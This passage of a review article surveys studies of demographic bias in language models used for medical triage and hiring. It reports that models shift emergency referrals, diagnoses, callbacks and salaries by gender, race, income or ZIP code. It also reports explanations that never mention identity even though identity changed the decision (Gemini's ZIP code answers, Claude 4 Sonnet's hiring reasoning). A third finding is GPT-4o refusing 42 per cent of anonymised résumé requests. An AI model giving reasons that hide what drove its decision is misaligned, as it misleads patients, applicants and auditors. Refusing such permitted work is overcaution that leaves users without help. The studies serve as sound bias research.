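*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) provides the clearest case of an explanation and a decision changing together. The patient in the study describes two weeks of headache that painkillers don't relieve, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Wong changed only the patient's age and gender and ran each version 30 times on three models. The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency room.

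| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The models rated the symptoms about equally severe for everyone, at 7 to 9 out of 10, but gave different diagnoses. They often diagnosed young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, raised pressure in the skull with no known cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Claude mentioned this condition for every 25-year-old of either sex, but for 97 per cent of the men it also listed a possible mass, such as a tumour. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a mass for a third of the 25-year-old men and none of the women.

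Wong concludes that gender changes the diagnosis, which then changes the urgency. This is plausible, but Wong didn't test it by giving the models a man's diagnosis for a woman, and some of the results don't fit. Gemini mentioned a mass in 87 per cent of its diagnoses for 25-year-old women but never sent them to the emergency room. Claude diagnosed 87 per cent of 38-year-old women with the pressure condition and sent all of them to the emergency room. The patient's age and gender may therefore also affect the decision directly.

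Wong also did not ask clinicians which patients should go to the emergency room. Many replies recommending a doctor's appointment for women called for urgent or prompt assessment, so the gap in urgency is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Wong nonetheless argues that everyone with these symptoms needs urgent investigation, because the pressure condition can cause permanent vision loss.

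*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of illnesses. The researchers wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They asked four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the five most likely diagnoses for male and female versions of each case. Depending on the model, the two lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58 to 78 per cent of cases.

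Some of this difference is probably random. When Tsintsiper and colleagues raised the temperature setting, which makes answers more variable, the overlap between GPT-4o mini's lists for men and women fell from 0.76 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. They didn't compare two lists for the same sex, so we don't know how much lists differ by chance and can't judge the 58 to 78 per cent against that.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

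Mahmud Omar, Shelly Soffer and colleagues published a much larger experiment in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's stated identity, and collected about 1.7 million outputs. The models had to decide how urgent the case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the main effects:

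| Patient's stated identity | Change in recommendations |
|---|---|
| Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ | More urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments |
| Some LGBTQIA+ groups | Mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as other groups |
| High income | More advanced imaging than for low- and middle-income patients |

All nine models showed these patterns, which don't simply amount to less care for marginalised patients. A Black patient could benefit from a faster assessment but be harmed by an unnecessary invasive procedure. The extra mental health assessments are the most relevant to attribution, because a model that recommends one may be treating a physical complaint as psychological. But a recommendation doesn't show which cause the model attributed the symptoms to.

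Newer models have not necessarily improved. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 emergency cases and the same number of identity labels as before. GPT-5's decisions varied with identity at least as much as GPT-4o's, and seemed to vary more on several measures.

### Women and men in emergency triage

Emergency departments in the United States commonly sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (not urgent). In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) added an invented name to each of 9,346 real records from a Boston hospital, then created matched pairs by changing only the name and gender. Five models assigned levels under four prompts, for a total of 374,275 evaluations.

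With the ordinary prompt, flip rates ranged from 9.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8 per cent for Nemotron-3-Super. A flip rate doesn't show whether the woman or the man was rated less urgent, so Young and Matthews also calculated the ratio of flips in which the woman was rated less urgent to flips in which the man was. A ratio of 1 means that flips went equally often in each direction.

| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women per flip against men | Flip rate without name, age and gender |
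|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Gemini and DeepSeek rated women as less urgent than men significantly more often than the reverse. Nemotron had a small bias in the opposite direction, and the other two models had no clear bias in either direction. The gap was widest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in only 10.

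The last column shows flip rates after the name, age and gender were removed. The two records in each pair should then be identical, so any remaining flips are probably random. DeepSeek flipped about as often on these records as on the originals, and Nemotron flipped more. Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender beyond random variation, but they measured that variation directly only for Gemini, whose answer changed in 2 of 499 repeated cases. For Nemotron and Mistral, the flip rates alone are not evidence that gender affects the answers.

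The direction of DeepSeek's flips is more convincing evidence of bias than their rate, because random flips should go equally often in each direction. The ratio of flips against women to flips against men was 2.15 with the original records and 1.00 after the identity details were removed. The first ratio means that about 765 of roughly 1,120 flips went against women and about 355 against men, a difference of about 4.4 per cent of all pairs. The same calculation for Gemini gives about 1.7 per cent.

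*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports net effects of a similar size. The researchers trained a model to imitate nurses' decisions in French and American records, then changed each patient's sex. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to get a less urgent level in the French data and 2.2 points more likely in the American data. Because the model learned from nurses' decisions, the gap may reflect bias in the records. It disappeared when the researchers removed all signs of sex from the records and retrained the model.

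An audit could easily miss DeepSeek's bias. Among patients it gave the same urgency level, almost equal shares of women and men had needed admission to hospital. A hospital that checked only this would conclude that the levels meant the same thing for both sexes, and would not notice that changing a patient from a man to a woman could lower the urgency DeepSeek assigned.

### Removing identity, adding instructions and asking for reasoning

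Removing the name, age and gender cut Gemini's flip rate from 11.7 to 0.5 per cent and barely changed its agreement with the nurses who had originally assessed the patients. Young and Matthews measured this agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and gives more weight to large disagreements than small ones. Gemini's score fell from 0.598 to 0.584, but Nemotron's fell from 0.436 to 0.208.

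Removing age may account for some of the lost agreement, since age can affect how urgently a patient needs care. In a follow-up, Young and Matthews removed only the name and gender, keeping the age. DeepSeek's ratio of flips against women was 1.25, compared with 1.00 when age was also removed, and they suggest that age carries some of the bias. But the two ratios are not directly comparable, because the follow-up compared each edited record with the original, while the main test compared two edited records with each other.

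Telling the models to ignore demographics had mixed results. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, but its flip rate stayed the same. Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7 to 34.3 per cent and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9 to 38.1 per cent.

Young and Matthews also asked the models to reason step by step about the complaint, the vital signs and the resources the patient would need. This lowered agreement with the nurses for all five models and raised the flip rate for four.

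| Model | Flip rate, ordinary prompt | Flip rate, step by step | Agreement, ordinary prompt | Agreement, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.6% | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 57.5% | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 46.9% | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 46.9% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.9% | 0.44 | −0.02 |

Gemini put 93 per cent of patients in the most urgent level, so its steady flip rate isn't evidence of fairness. Young and Matthews think listing risk factors led the models to treat each one as a reason for more urgency. The higher flip rates could also be partly random, since a longer answer has more places where two runs can diverge. Young and Matthews tested only one such prompt, on models that don't reason at length by default, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

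Training a model on triage cases may work better than giving it instructions. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on children's emergency cases. The prompt told the models to disregard race, language, insurance and housing, but adding a phrase about race or language still changed GPT-OSS-120B's triage level in 53 per cent of cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 19 per cent before training on triage cases and 5 per cent afterwards.

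These figures compare records with and without an added phrase, so they include the effect of adding any text at all. Before training, Qwen changed its level in 15.9 per cent of cases when the phrase said the child was white and in 19.0 per cent when it said the child was Black. The gap between these two figures is a better guide to racial bias than either figure alone.

A model could also score well on this test by ignoring everything added to the record. Aljohani and colleagues ruled this out by adding clinical facts that should change the urgency level. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the trained model raised the urgency level in every case.

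### Same symptoms, different postcode

In another experiment, reported in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave the same three models the same headache symptoms and varied only the patient's ZIP code (the American postcode). Wong compared six pairs of areas, each with one rich and one poor. One pair was New York's Upper East Side, where the median household income is about $159,000, and part of the South Bronx, where it is about $24,000.

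Gemini 3.5 Flash sent patients from the poorer areas to the emergency room 75.1 per cent of the time and those from the richer areas 63.7 per cent of the time, a gap of 11.4 percentage points that ran in the same direction in all six pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no difference. GPT-5.4-mini showed a gap of 2 points, but only two of the six pairs had a gap in that direction.

All three models' answers changed when the patient stated their circumstances. Gemini recommended the emergency room for 23 per cent of patients from "one of the nicer postcodes", compared with 73 per cent of those in public housing. Claude recommended it for 63 per cent of patients with private insurance and all of those without insurance. Gemini's severity ratings hardly changed, so it seems to have assessed the danger as the same but recommended a different place to go.

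None of Gemini's 2,100 explanations in the ZIP code test mentioned income, cost, access to care or location. Gemini repeated the same clinical warning signs for rich and poor areas, leaving the ZIP code's influence unstated.

Sending poorer patients to the emergency room more often may be good advice. An uninsured American may be unable to get a specialist appointment next week, whereas an emergency department has a legal duty to treat her even if she cannot pay. Doctors routinely consider such circumstances when they decide where to send a patient, and the model's advice may reflect them too.

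Wong takes this objection seriously and doesn't claim that the extra referrals are wrong. But a ZIP code describes an area, and many people in a poor area have insurance and a regular doctor. A doctor who takes access into account can tell the patient, who can then correct a mistaken assumption. Gemini's patients couldn't do this, and they had asked only about their symptoms. Wong also argues that these symptoms need urgent assessment whatever the patient's income. On this view, Gemini sent too few people from rich areas to the emergency room, and poor access to care cannot justify that.

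The argument about silence is the strongest because it holds even if the referrals are sensible. The argument about urgency depends on a medical judgement that Wong did not check with clinicians. A model could avoid the problem by asking the patient whether she can see a doctor within a day or two, instead of guessing from her neighbourhood.

Wong also tested an instruction to judge urgency independently of the patient's job, insurance or address and to consider the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. This reduced Gemini's ZIP code gap from 11.4 to 5.8 points, although the gap in the San Francisco Bay Area widened. Gemini's range across stated circumstances fell from 50 points to 17, and Claude's fell from 37 to zero.

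The experiment used only one set of symptoms, so it can't show whether Gemini would treat chest pain or a broken wrist the same way. A trial with abdominal symptoms was uninformative because the models sent every patient to the emergency room. ZIP codes differ in racial make-up and population density as well as income, and Wong did not separate their effects.

### When the model names identity as its reason

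The models were much more open in a study of drug side effects. In *Robust or Suggestible?*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) took 1,000 reports of cancer patients who had experienced a side effect and asked GPT-4o and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a model trained on medical text, whether the side effect would happen. They varied details such as the patient's education, housing, insurance and religion, and kept the drug, disease, age, sex and weight the same.

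Both models generally predicted harm more often for disadvantaged patients. Acting as a general practitioner, GPT-4o predicted the side effect for 76 per cent of homeless patients and 52 per cent of homeowners. Liu and colleagues call these figures accuracy because every patient in the data had experienced the side effect. A model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the higher figure for homeless patients doesn't mean the model analysed their cases better.

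One reason GPT-4o gave was that "college graduates may adhere better to medication guidance", which attributes more effort or understanding to them than to other patients. If a doctor applied the same reasoning to a patient with little schooling who wasn't recovering, she might assume that he had skipped his tablets. Another response claimed that high school graduates were more likely to lose their hair during chemotherapy.

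GPT-4o mentioned temporary housing in about half of its explanations for patients who had it, but a lack of high school education in no more than 1 per cent. Yet it predicted harm more often for the least educated patients than for those with postgraduate degrees.

The wording of the prompt explains at least part of the contrast with the ZIP code experiment. Liu and colleagues told the models that the answer without any personal details was "yes", then instructed them to incorporate the patient's background and reconsider. This all but asked the models to cite identity, so the study shows what reasons they give when prompted this way but provides little evidence of how often they would give such reasons unprompted.

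### When identity is clinically relevant

A model's answer should sometimes change with the patient's sex or age, although the tests so far treat a changed answer as a warning sign. A 25-year-old woman with severe pain low in her abdomen may have an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill her, and a model that ignored her sex could miss it. Young and Matthews left 22 records out of their matched pairs because the complaints involved conditions such as pregnancy or prostate disease. Age matters too, because the likely causes of a new headache at 65 differ from those at 25.

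A simple formula helps to separate justified differences from unjustified ones. Let $x$ be the symptoms, $a$ the patient's identity, $d$ a possible illness and $H(d)$ the harm of waiting if the patient has that illness. The expected harm of waiting is:

$$U(x,a) = \sum_d P(d \mid x,a)\,H(d)$$

Identity can legitimately change $P$, the probability of each illness, but whether it should also change the decision depends on $H$, the harm of waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $H$ is 10 for a tumour and 8 for the pressure condition in Wong's first experiment, and that anyone whose expected harm is above 7 should go to the emergency room. If a tumour is the cause for 60 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, and the pressure condition is the cause for the rest, the expected harm is 9.2 for men and 8.4 for women, so both should go. If $H$ were only 3 for the pressure condition, the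 expected harm would be 7.2 for men and 4.4 for women, and sending only the men would be reasonable.

Wong believes the first case is closer to the truth, and therefore accepts different diagnoses for young men and women but objects to different levels of urgency. Under the stricter rule in the ZIP code experiment's instruction, only the worst plausible cause counts, so identity matters only when it makes a dangerous illness plausible or rules one out. This rule protects patients with rare conditions, but it would also send more people to crowded emergency departments.

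Ancestry is harder to handle, because medicine has a history of false claims about race. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Same child, different risk* that doctors use different body mass index thresholds for Asian patients. They also cite research in which commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences in lung capacity and pain thresholds. A model that responds to ancestry might therefore be applying a current guideline or repeating a debunked claim, and a flip rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

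Wang and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese. The prompt said the children were the same except for their sex, race, family income or whether they lived in a city. The models chose the child from the poorer family in 40 of 42 comparisons. Most models also chose the Black or Hispanic child over the white child in most comparisons.

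These answers match American averages, since obesity is more common among Black, Hispanic and poorer children. But much of that difference comes from food, neighbourhoods and access to care, which the prompt said were equal. A parent could easily take the answer to mean that the child's race or family itself caused the obesity. Western models tended to choose the rural child over the city child, while Chinese models tended to do the opposite, so at least some answers seem to depend on where the developer is based.

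Models are also inconsistent about when a patient's gender matters. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) asked models with male, female or unspecified personas whether the patient's gender was relevant to a case. In neurology, Llama-3.1-8B judged it relevant in none of the cases with a female persona, a third with a male persona and half with an unspecified one, while GPT-4.1's rate stayed the same. Some judgements were also contradictory. In one set of lung cases, the patient's gender was judged "necessary" 44 per cent of the time but "relevant" only 22 per cent.

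## Hiring and the workplace: screening, pay and written evaluations

An applicant's sex or race almost never justifies a different hiring decision, whereas a patient's sex can justify a different diagnosis. In hiring, researchers can therefore treat a consistent gap within matched pairs as unequal treatment. Most studies have measured decisions, such as who gets an interview. A few have examined the reasons models write, but there is little evidence on how models explain an employee's success or failure.

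### Who gets an interview

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In one experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, a distinctively Black name lowered an applicant's chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran a similar test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. It used about 6,000 real entry-level job postings with four pairs of profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview, without giving reasons. A separate comparison of men and women covered 13 of the models.

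| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 towards white names | 1.92 towards men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 towards women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 towards Black names | 2.12 towards women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 towards Black names | 0.18 towards women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 towards Black names | No clear gap |
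| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one to favour white names or men. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B. The other four had no clear gap. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender comparison favoured women. The smallest gaps, including Gemini's on race and Gemma's on gender, are not significant after correcting for the number of models.

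The gap in callbacks can be small even when changing the name changes many decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave the Black-named and white-named applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, a flip rate of about 15 per cent. Based on figures from Gao and colleagues, roughly 2,180 of these flips favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one, so most cancelled out. Gemma 4 31B's flip rate was only about 2 per cent.

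Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias has reversed between model generations. They suggest that developers' later training first pushed models towards favouring minority applicants and then, as the methods improved, towards neutrality. But their evidence for 2023 comes from a single model, and other tests of GPT-3.5 give conflicting results on the direction of its bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry covered by an earlier benchmark, JobFair. The evidence that recent models tend to favour women and Black applicants is much stronger than the evidence that earlier ones did the opposite. To test whether later training caused the change, researchers would have to compare a model before and after that training.

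The preference for women also appears outside Western hiring. Hoffstedde and colleagues converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, score each under 12 men's and 12 women's names. On a scale from 1 to 10, résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The gap was significant for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, and it appeared for finance managers and doctors as well as for secretaries and nurses.

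### Comparing two applicants

Recruiters often ask which of two people is better, and the order in which the candidates are listed can affect a model's answer. In the Manhattan Institute's experiments, 20 models chose women in 56.4 per cent of decisions with a favourable outcome, such as a promotion or a loan, and the candidate listed first in 57.2 per cent.

Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, found a much larger order effect when the candidates had identical credentials. They told six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to choose between two applicants, one white and the other from one or more disadvantaged groups (a Black working-class woman, for example). All six favoured the applicant presented first.

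The researchers then reversed the order and measured the effects of candidate order and identity separately, each on a scale from −1 to +1. The preference for the first candidate ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 0.80, while its preference for the disadvantaged candidate was only 0.11. A test that always listed the white candidate first would have made Sonnet appear to favour white applicants, although it slightly favoured disadvantaged candidates. An employer who lists applicants alphabetically could introduce a bias unrelated to race or gender, or one that correlates with ethnicity because surnames do.

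### Salary estimates and written recommendations

Interview decisions suggest that recent models favour women, but salary estimates have favoured men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymous résumés and wrote twelve versions of each, for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, so most of the results describe older systems.

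The versions differed in titles, pronouns and descriptions as well as names. In one example, the woman is Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the man is Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Their work history, education and skills are the same word for word. Keita and colleagues added the differing descriptions because people tend to describe women in warmer terms and men in more assertive ones.

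Every model estimated a higher average salary for the men, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The gap appeared both when the models acted as an ordinary recruiter and when they acted as a senior expert with fairness training. When the researchers supplied the full résumé but told the models to consider only the name, the gap grew in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. Differences between racial groups were less consistent. In the recruiter's role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama.

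The job lists show how easily random variation can look like bias. GPT-4o mini's top-five lists for the man and the woman overlapped by only 0.37 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But in a small check with eight other résumés, two answers to the same prompt overlapped by 0.52 and answers for a man and a woman by 0.53, so gender had no detectable effect on overlap in that check. The first job on the men's lists was consistently more often managerial, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. This could reflect descriptions such as "senior manager", which only the men's versions contained.

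The written recommendations used more warm adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men. Keita and colleagues classified the adjectives with a published dictionary whose categories include Warmth and Agency (roughly, assertiveness). The share of Warmth words was 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points higher for women, and the share of Agency words was 0.33 to 2.09 points higher for men. About two-thirds of the Agency words were the word "strong".

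Much of this difference came from the résumés. A model that reads "empathetic" in Emily's profile may repeat it. When the researchers removed the inserted words from both recommendations in each pair, the differences shrank sharply. In the recruiter's role, GPT-4o mini and Mistral no longer described women in significantly warmer terms. About 70 per cent of DeepSeek's difference remained, so copying doesn't explain all of it.

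Keita and colleagues say their results match a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues of reference letters written by language models. Human referees show a similar pattern. These letters and recommendations describe a person's character, which is related to attribution but different, since "She is supportive" doesn't explain why a project succeeded. The description may still affect later readers, especially as people often follow a system's biased advice.

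### Separating the name from the wording

Emily and Ryan's salaries could differ because of their names or because a "technical lead" earns more than a "people manager". Keita and colleagues separated these influences on 300 of the résumés by adding two versions to the original man and woman. One had a man's name and pronouns with the woman's description, and the other had a woman's name and pronouns with the man's description.

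Let $S_{mf}$ be the average salary for a man's name with a woman's description, and name the other three combinations in the same way. The two effects are:

$$\text{name effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{mm} - S_{fm}) + (S_{mf} - S_{ff})\big]$$

$$\text{wording effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{mm} - S_{mf}) + (S_{fm} - S_{ff})\big]$$

The name effect is the change in salary when the name, title and pronouns change but the description stays the same. The wording effect is the change in salary when only the description changes. They add up to $S_{mm} - S_{ff}$, the full gap between the original man and woman. The table shows both effects as a percentage of the original women's average salary. Positive numbers mean a higher salary for the man's name or the man's description, and "n.s." marks results that are not statistically significant.

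| Model | Name effect, recruiter | Wording effect, recruiter | Name effect, senior expert | Wording effect, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41 (n.s.) | +1.03 | −0.19 (n.s.) | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +0.45 (n.s.) | +1.51 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +0.47 (n.s.) | +2.85 |

The wording raised the salary in all eight cases, while the name clearly raised it in only four. For GPT-4o mini, there is no good evidence that a man's name raised the salary. An experiment with only the original versions would have shown a gender gap for this model, but not that the gap came from the descriptions.

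The wording effect is not necessarily discrimination, since a model could reasonably predict higher pay for a technical lead than for a people manager. It becomes a problem if employers describe equally capable men and women differently, because even a model that ignores names would pass on the difference.

In the recommendations, changing only the name had almost no detectable effect on the number of warm or assertive adjectives. Only one of 16 comparisons was significant, and there the man's name led to fewer assertive words. For most of these models, the name therefore affected the salary estimate without visibly changing how the recommendation described the person. Counting adjectives can't show whether the names changed anything else in the text, such as the reason for recommending someone.

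### Why interviews and salaries point in different directions

Differences in cues and models explain some, but not all, of the disagreement between Gao and colleagues and Keita and colleagues. GPT-3.5 favoured men in both studies, and GPT-4o mini's higher salaries for men seem to come from the wording, which Gao and colleagues kept the same. But a man's name alone still raised the recruiter's salary estimate for DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral.

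The tasks also differ in that an interview decision is about what should happen to an applicant, while a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay. A model that has learned that women earn less may predict a lower salary for a woman and still select her for an interview.

Bhargava and colleagues provide indirect support for this explanation. They asked models both who was *likely* to be picked and who *should* be picked. In one example, two equally qualified people compete for a technician job interview. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the white candidate would be picked, citing research on discrimination, but recommended the other candidate. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally in both answers. Across the benchmark, models that made a prediction usually picked the more privileged candidate, although that candidate was also mentioned first in the main test.

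Bhargava and colleagues did not ask about salaries, so the explanation remains untested. A simple way to test it would be to ask the same model both what an applicant is likely to earn and what an employer should offer her. The distinction matters because a manager could easily offer the predicted salary and carry an existing pay gap into a new contract. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that measuring a model's bias requires several kinds of question.

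### The same qualification with a different weight

Two groups can have the same average score even if a model judges them by different standards. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash for this. They work for Malt, an online freelancer marketplace, and built 10,800 profiles of software developers from every combination of features such as skills, experience, price and reputation. First names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The model scored each profile against 16 project descriptions, on a ten-point scale of how likely the person was to be hired.

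On average, the name made almost no difference to the score. Women scored 0.002 points higher than European men, and Arab men scored 0.001 points higher than European men, but neither difference was significant. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points.

To find out whether the model weighted experience differently by group, Hoffmann and colleagues used a regression with interaction terms. With only experience and ethnicity, it would look like this:

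$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 A + \beta_3 (L \times A)$$

Here $L$ is 1 if the candidate has too little experience, and $A$ is 1 if he has an Arabic name. Otherwise each is 0. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the penalty for inexperience among European men, and $\beta_2$ is the difference between the two groups when both are experienced. The interaction term $\beta_3$ is the *extra* effect of inexperience for Arab men, so it does not show by itself which group scores higher.

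The model scored Arab men who matched the project perfectly 0.026 points lower than equally suitable European men. But it penalised inexperience less for Arab men (interaction +0.071), so an inexperienced Arab man would score 0.045 points *higher* than an inexperienced European man if both were otherwise ideal. It penalised having no completed projects and no badge on the platform more for Arab men (interaction −0.068). With the starting difference, this puts an Arab newcomer about 0.094 points behind a European one. These differences partly cancel in an average.

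Gemini penalised women less than men for inexperience and for asking above the client's budget, but more for asking below it. Its explanations sometimes cited a low price as a sign of limited experience, an internal cause, although a freelancer might also cut her price because work is scarce, an external cause. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test whether the model explained men's and women's low prices differently, but their profiles would be well suited to such a test.

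The paper's conclusion that weaker qualifications hurt minority candidates more holds for Arab men with weak reputations, but the model penalized them less for inexperience and for lacking the right skills. These effects are tiny compared with the 2.25-point penalty for inexperience, and they come from a single model. They could still decide between closely matched candidates, and names mattered more when the model ranked candidates side by side.

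### Performance reviews, feedback and code review

A model is most likely to explain why an employee did well or badly in an appraisal. Raj and colleagues' benchmark includes successes and failures at work, but describes each in one sentence. The closest test with longer documents is the Manhattan Institute's failed-project scenario, in which models read two performance reviews and assigned blame. They blamed men and women about equally. Across all 12 scenarios with an unfavourable outcome, they selected men 51.3 per cent of the time, and they blamed one sex significantly more often only in disputes between couples.

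The effect of phrasing that Van Koevering and Field found could also extend to performance reviews, which were among their writing tasks. Two managers could get different drafts about the same employee because one writes more tentatively than the other. The study measured the style of the text, not the reasons given for an employee's results.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, had six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, give feedback on 600 school essays. The feedback tended to give writers more choice when the cues were male and to be more controlling when they were female. A manager's feedback could differ in the same way, with one employee invited to "consider another approach" and another told to follow a procedure.

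However, stating the writer's gender in the prompt affected only the GPT and Llama models. For the other cue, Du and colleagues swapped gendered words inside the essays, for example changing a woman in a driverless car to a man. This changes the people in the essay but not necessarily what the model infers about the writer, so it is weak evidence of how models would treat male and female employees.

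Code reviewers decide whether to accept a colleague's program. In Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues' *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), programmers solved two tasks with help from language models, and other models then reviewed the results. The reviewing models approved women's code in 70.6 per cent of reviews and men's in 62.9 per cent, although the programs were of similar measured quality. The gap was 2.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and 16.4 for the Llama models hosted by Groq. When each provider was considered separately, only Groq's gap was significant.

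The men and women wrote different programs, so the models may have responded to differences in the code that the automatic measures missed. The models also reviewed each of the 97 programs about 11 times, so the 1,067 reviews provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. One table in the paper lists 58 programs by women and 39 by men, but the number of reviews for each group implies the reverse. Janzen and colleagues call their study a pilot, and the approval gap needs to be tested again with the same code under different names.

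### Realistic details and anti-bias instructions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that telling a model not to discriminate works in simple tests but can fail when the prompt is more like a real hiring task. They had models screen IT résumés with names that suggested the applicant was a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, such as a reminder of discrimination law.

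When the prompt included little other context, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black applicants grew from about 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Across all the tests, average gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

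Asking the leading models for reasons before they decided removed the measurable race gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity might be responsible, but deleting them left the gap about the same. Nobody knows exactly which feature of the longer prompt causes the change. Realistic prompts don't always produce a large gap either. Gao and colleagues used real companies and job titles and found race gaps of no more than about 3 points.

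The models' stated reasoning did not show that race or gender affected their decisions. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Karvonen and Marks did not check whether its explanations also changed, for example whether it read the same short job as a sign of ambition in one applicant and unreliability in another.

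An instruction in Japanese to ignore names and gender also made little difference in Hoffstedde and colleagues' experiment. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of women's advantage, but GPT-4o then refused 42 per cent of the requests because the anonymised text triggered its safety filter. Other details can also signal identity. When Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college alumni network, some models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those of Georgetown and Emory.

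### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's internal calculations. At each layer, or stage of processing, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. They ran models on short invented scenarios and averaged the activations separately for Black and white people. They then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in which the activations changed with race, and found a direction for gender in the same way.

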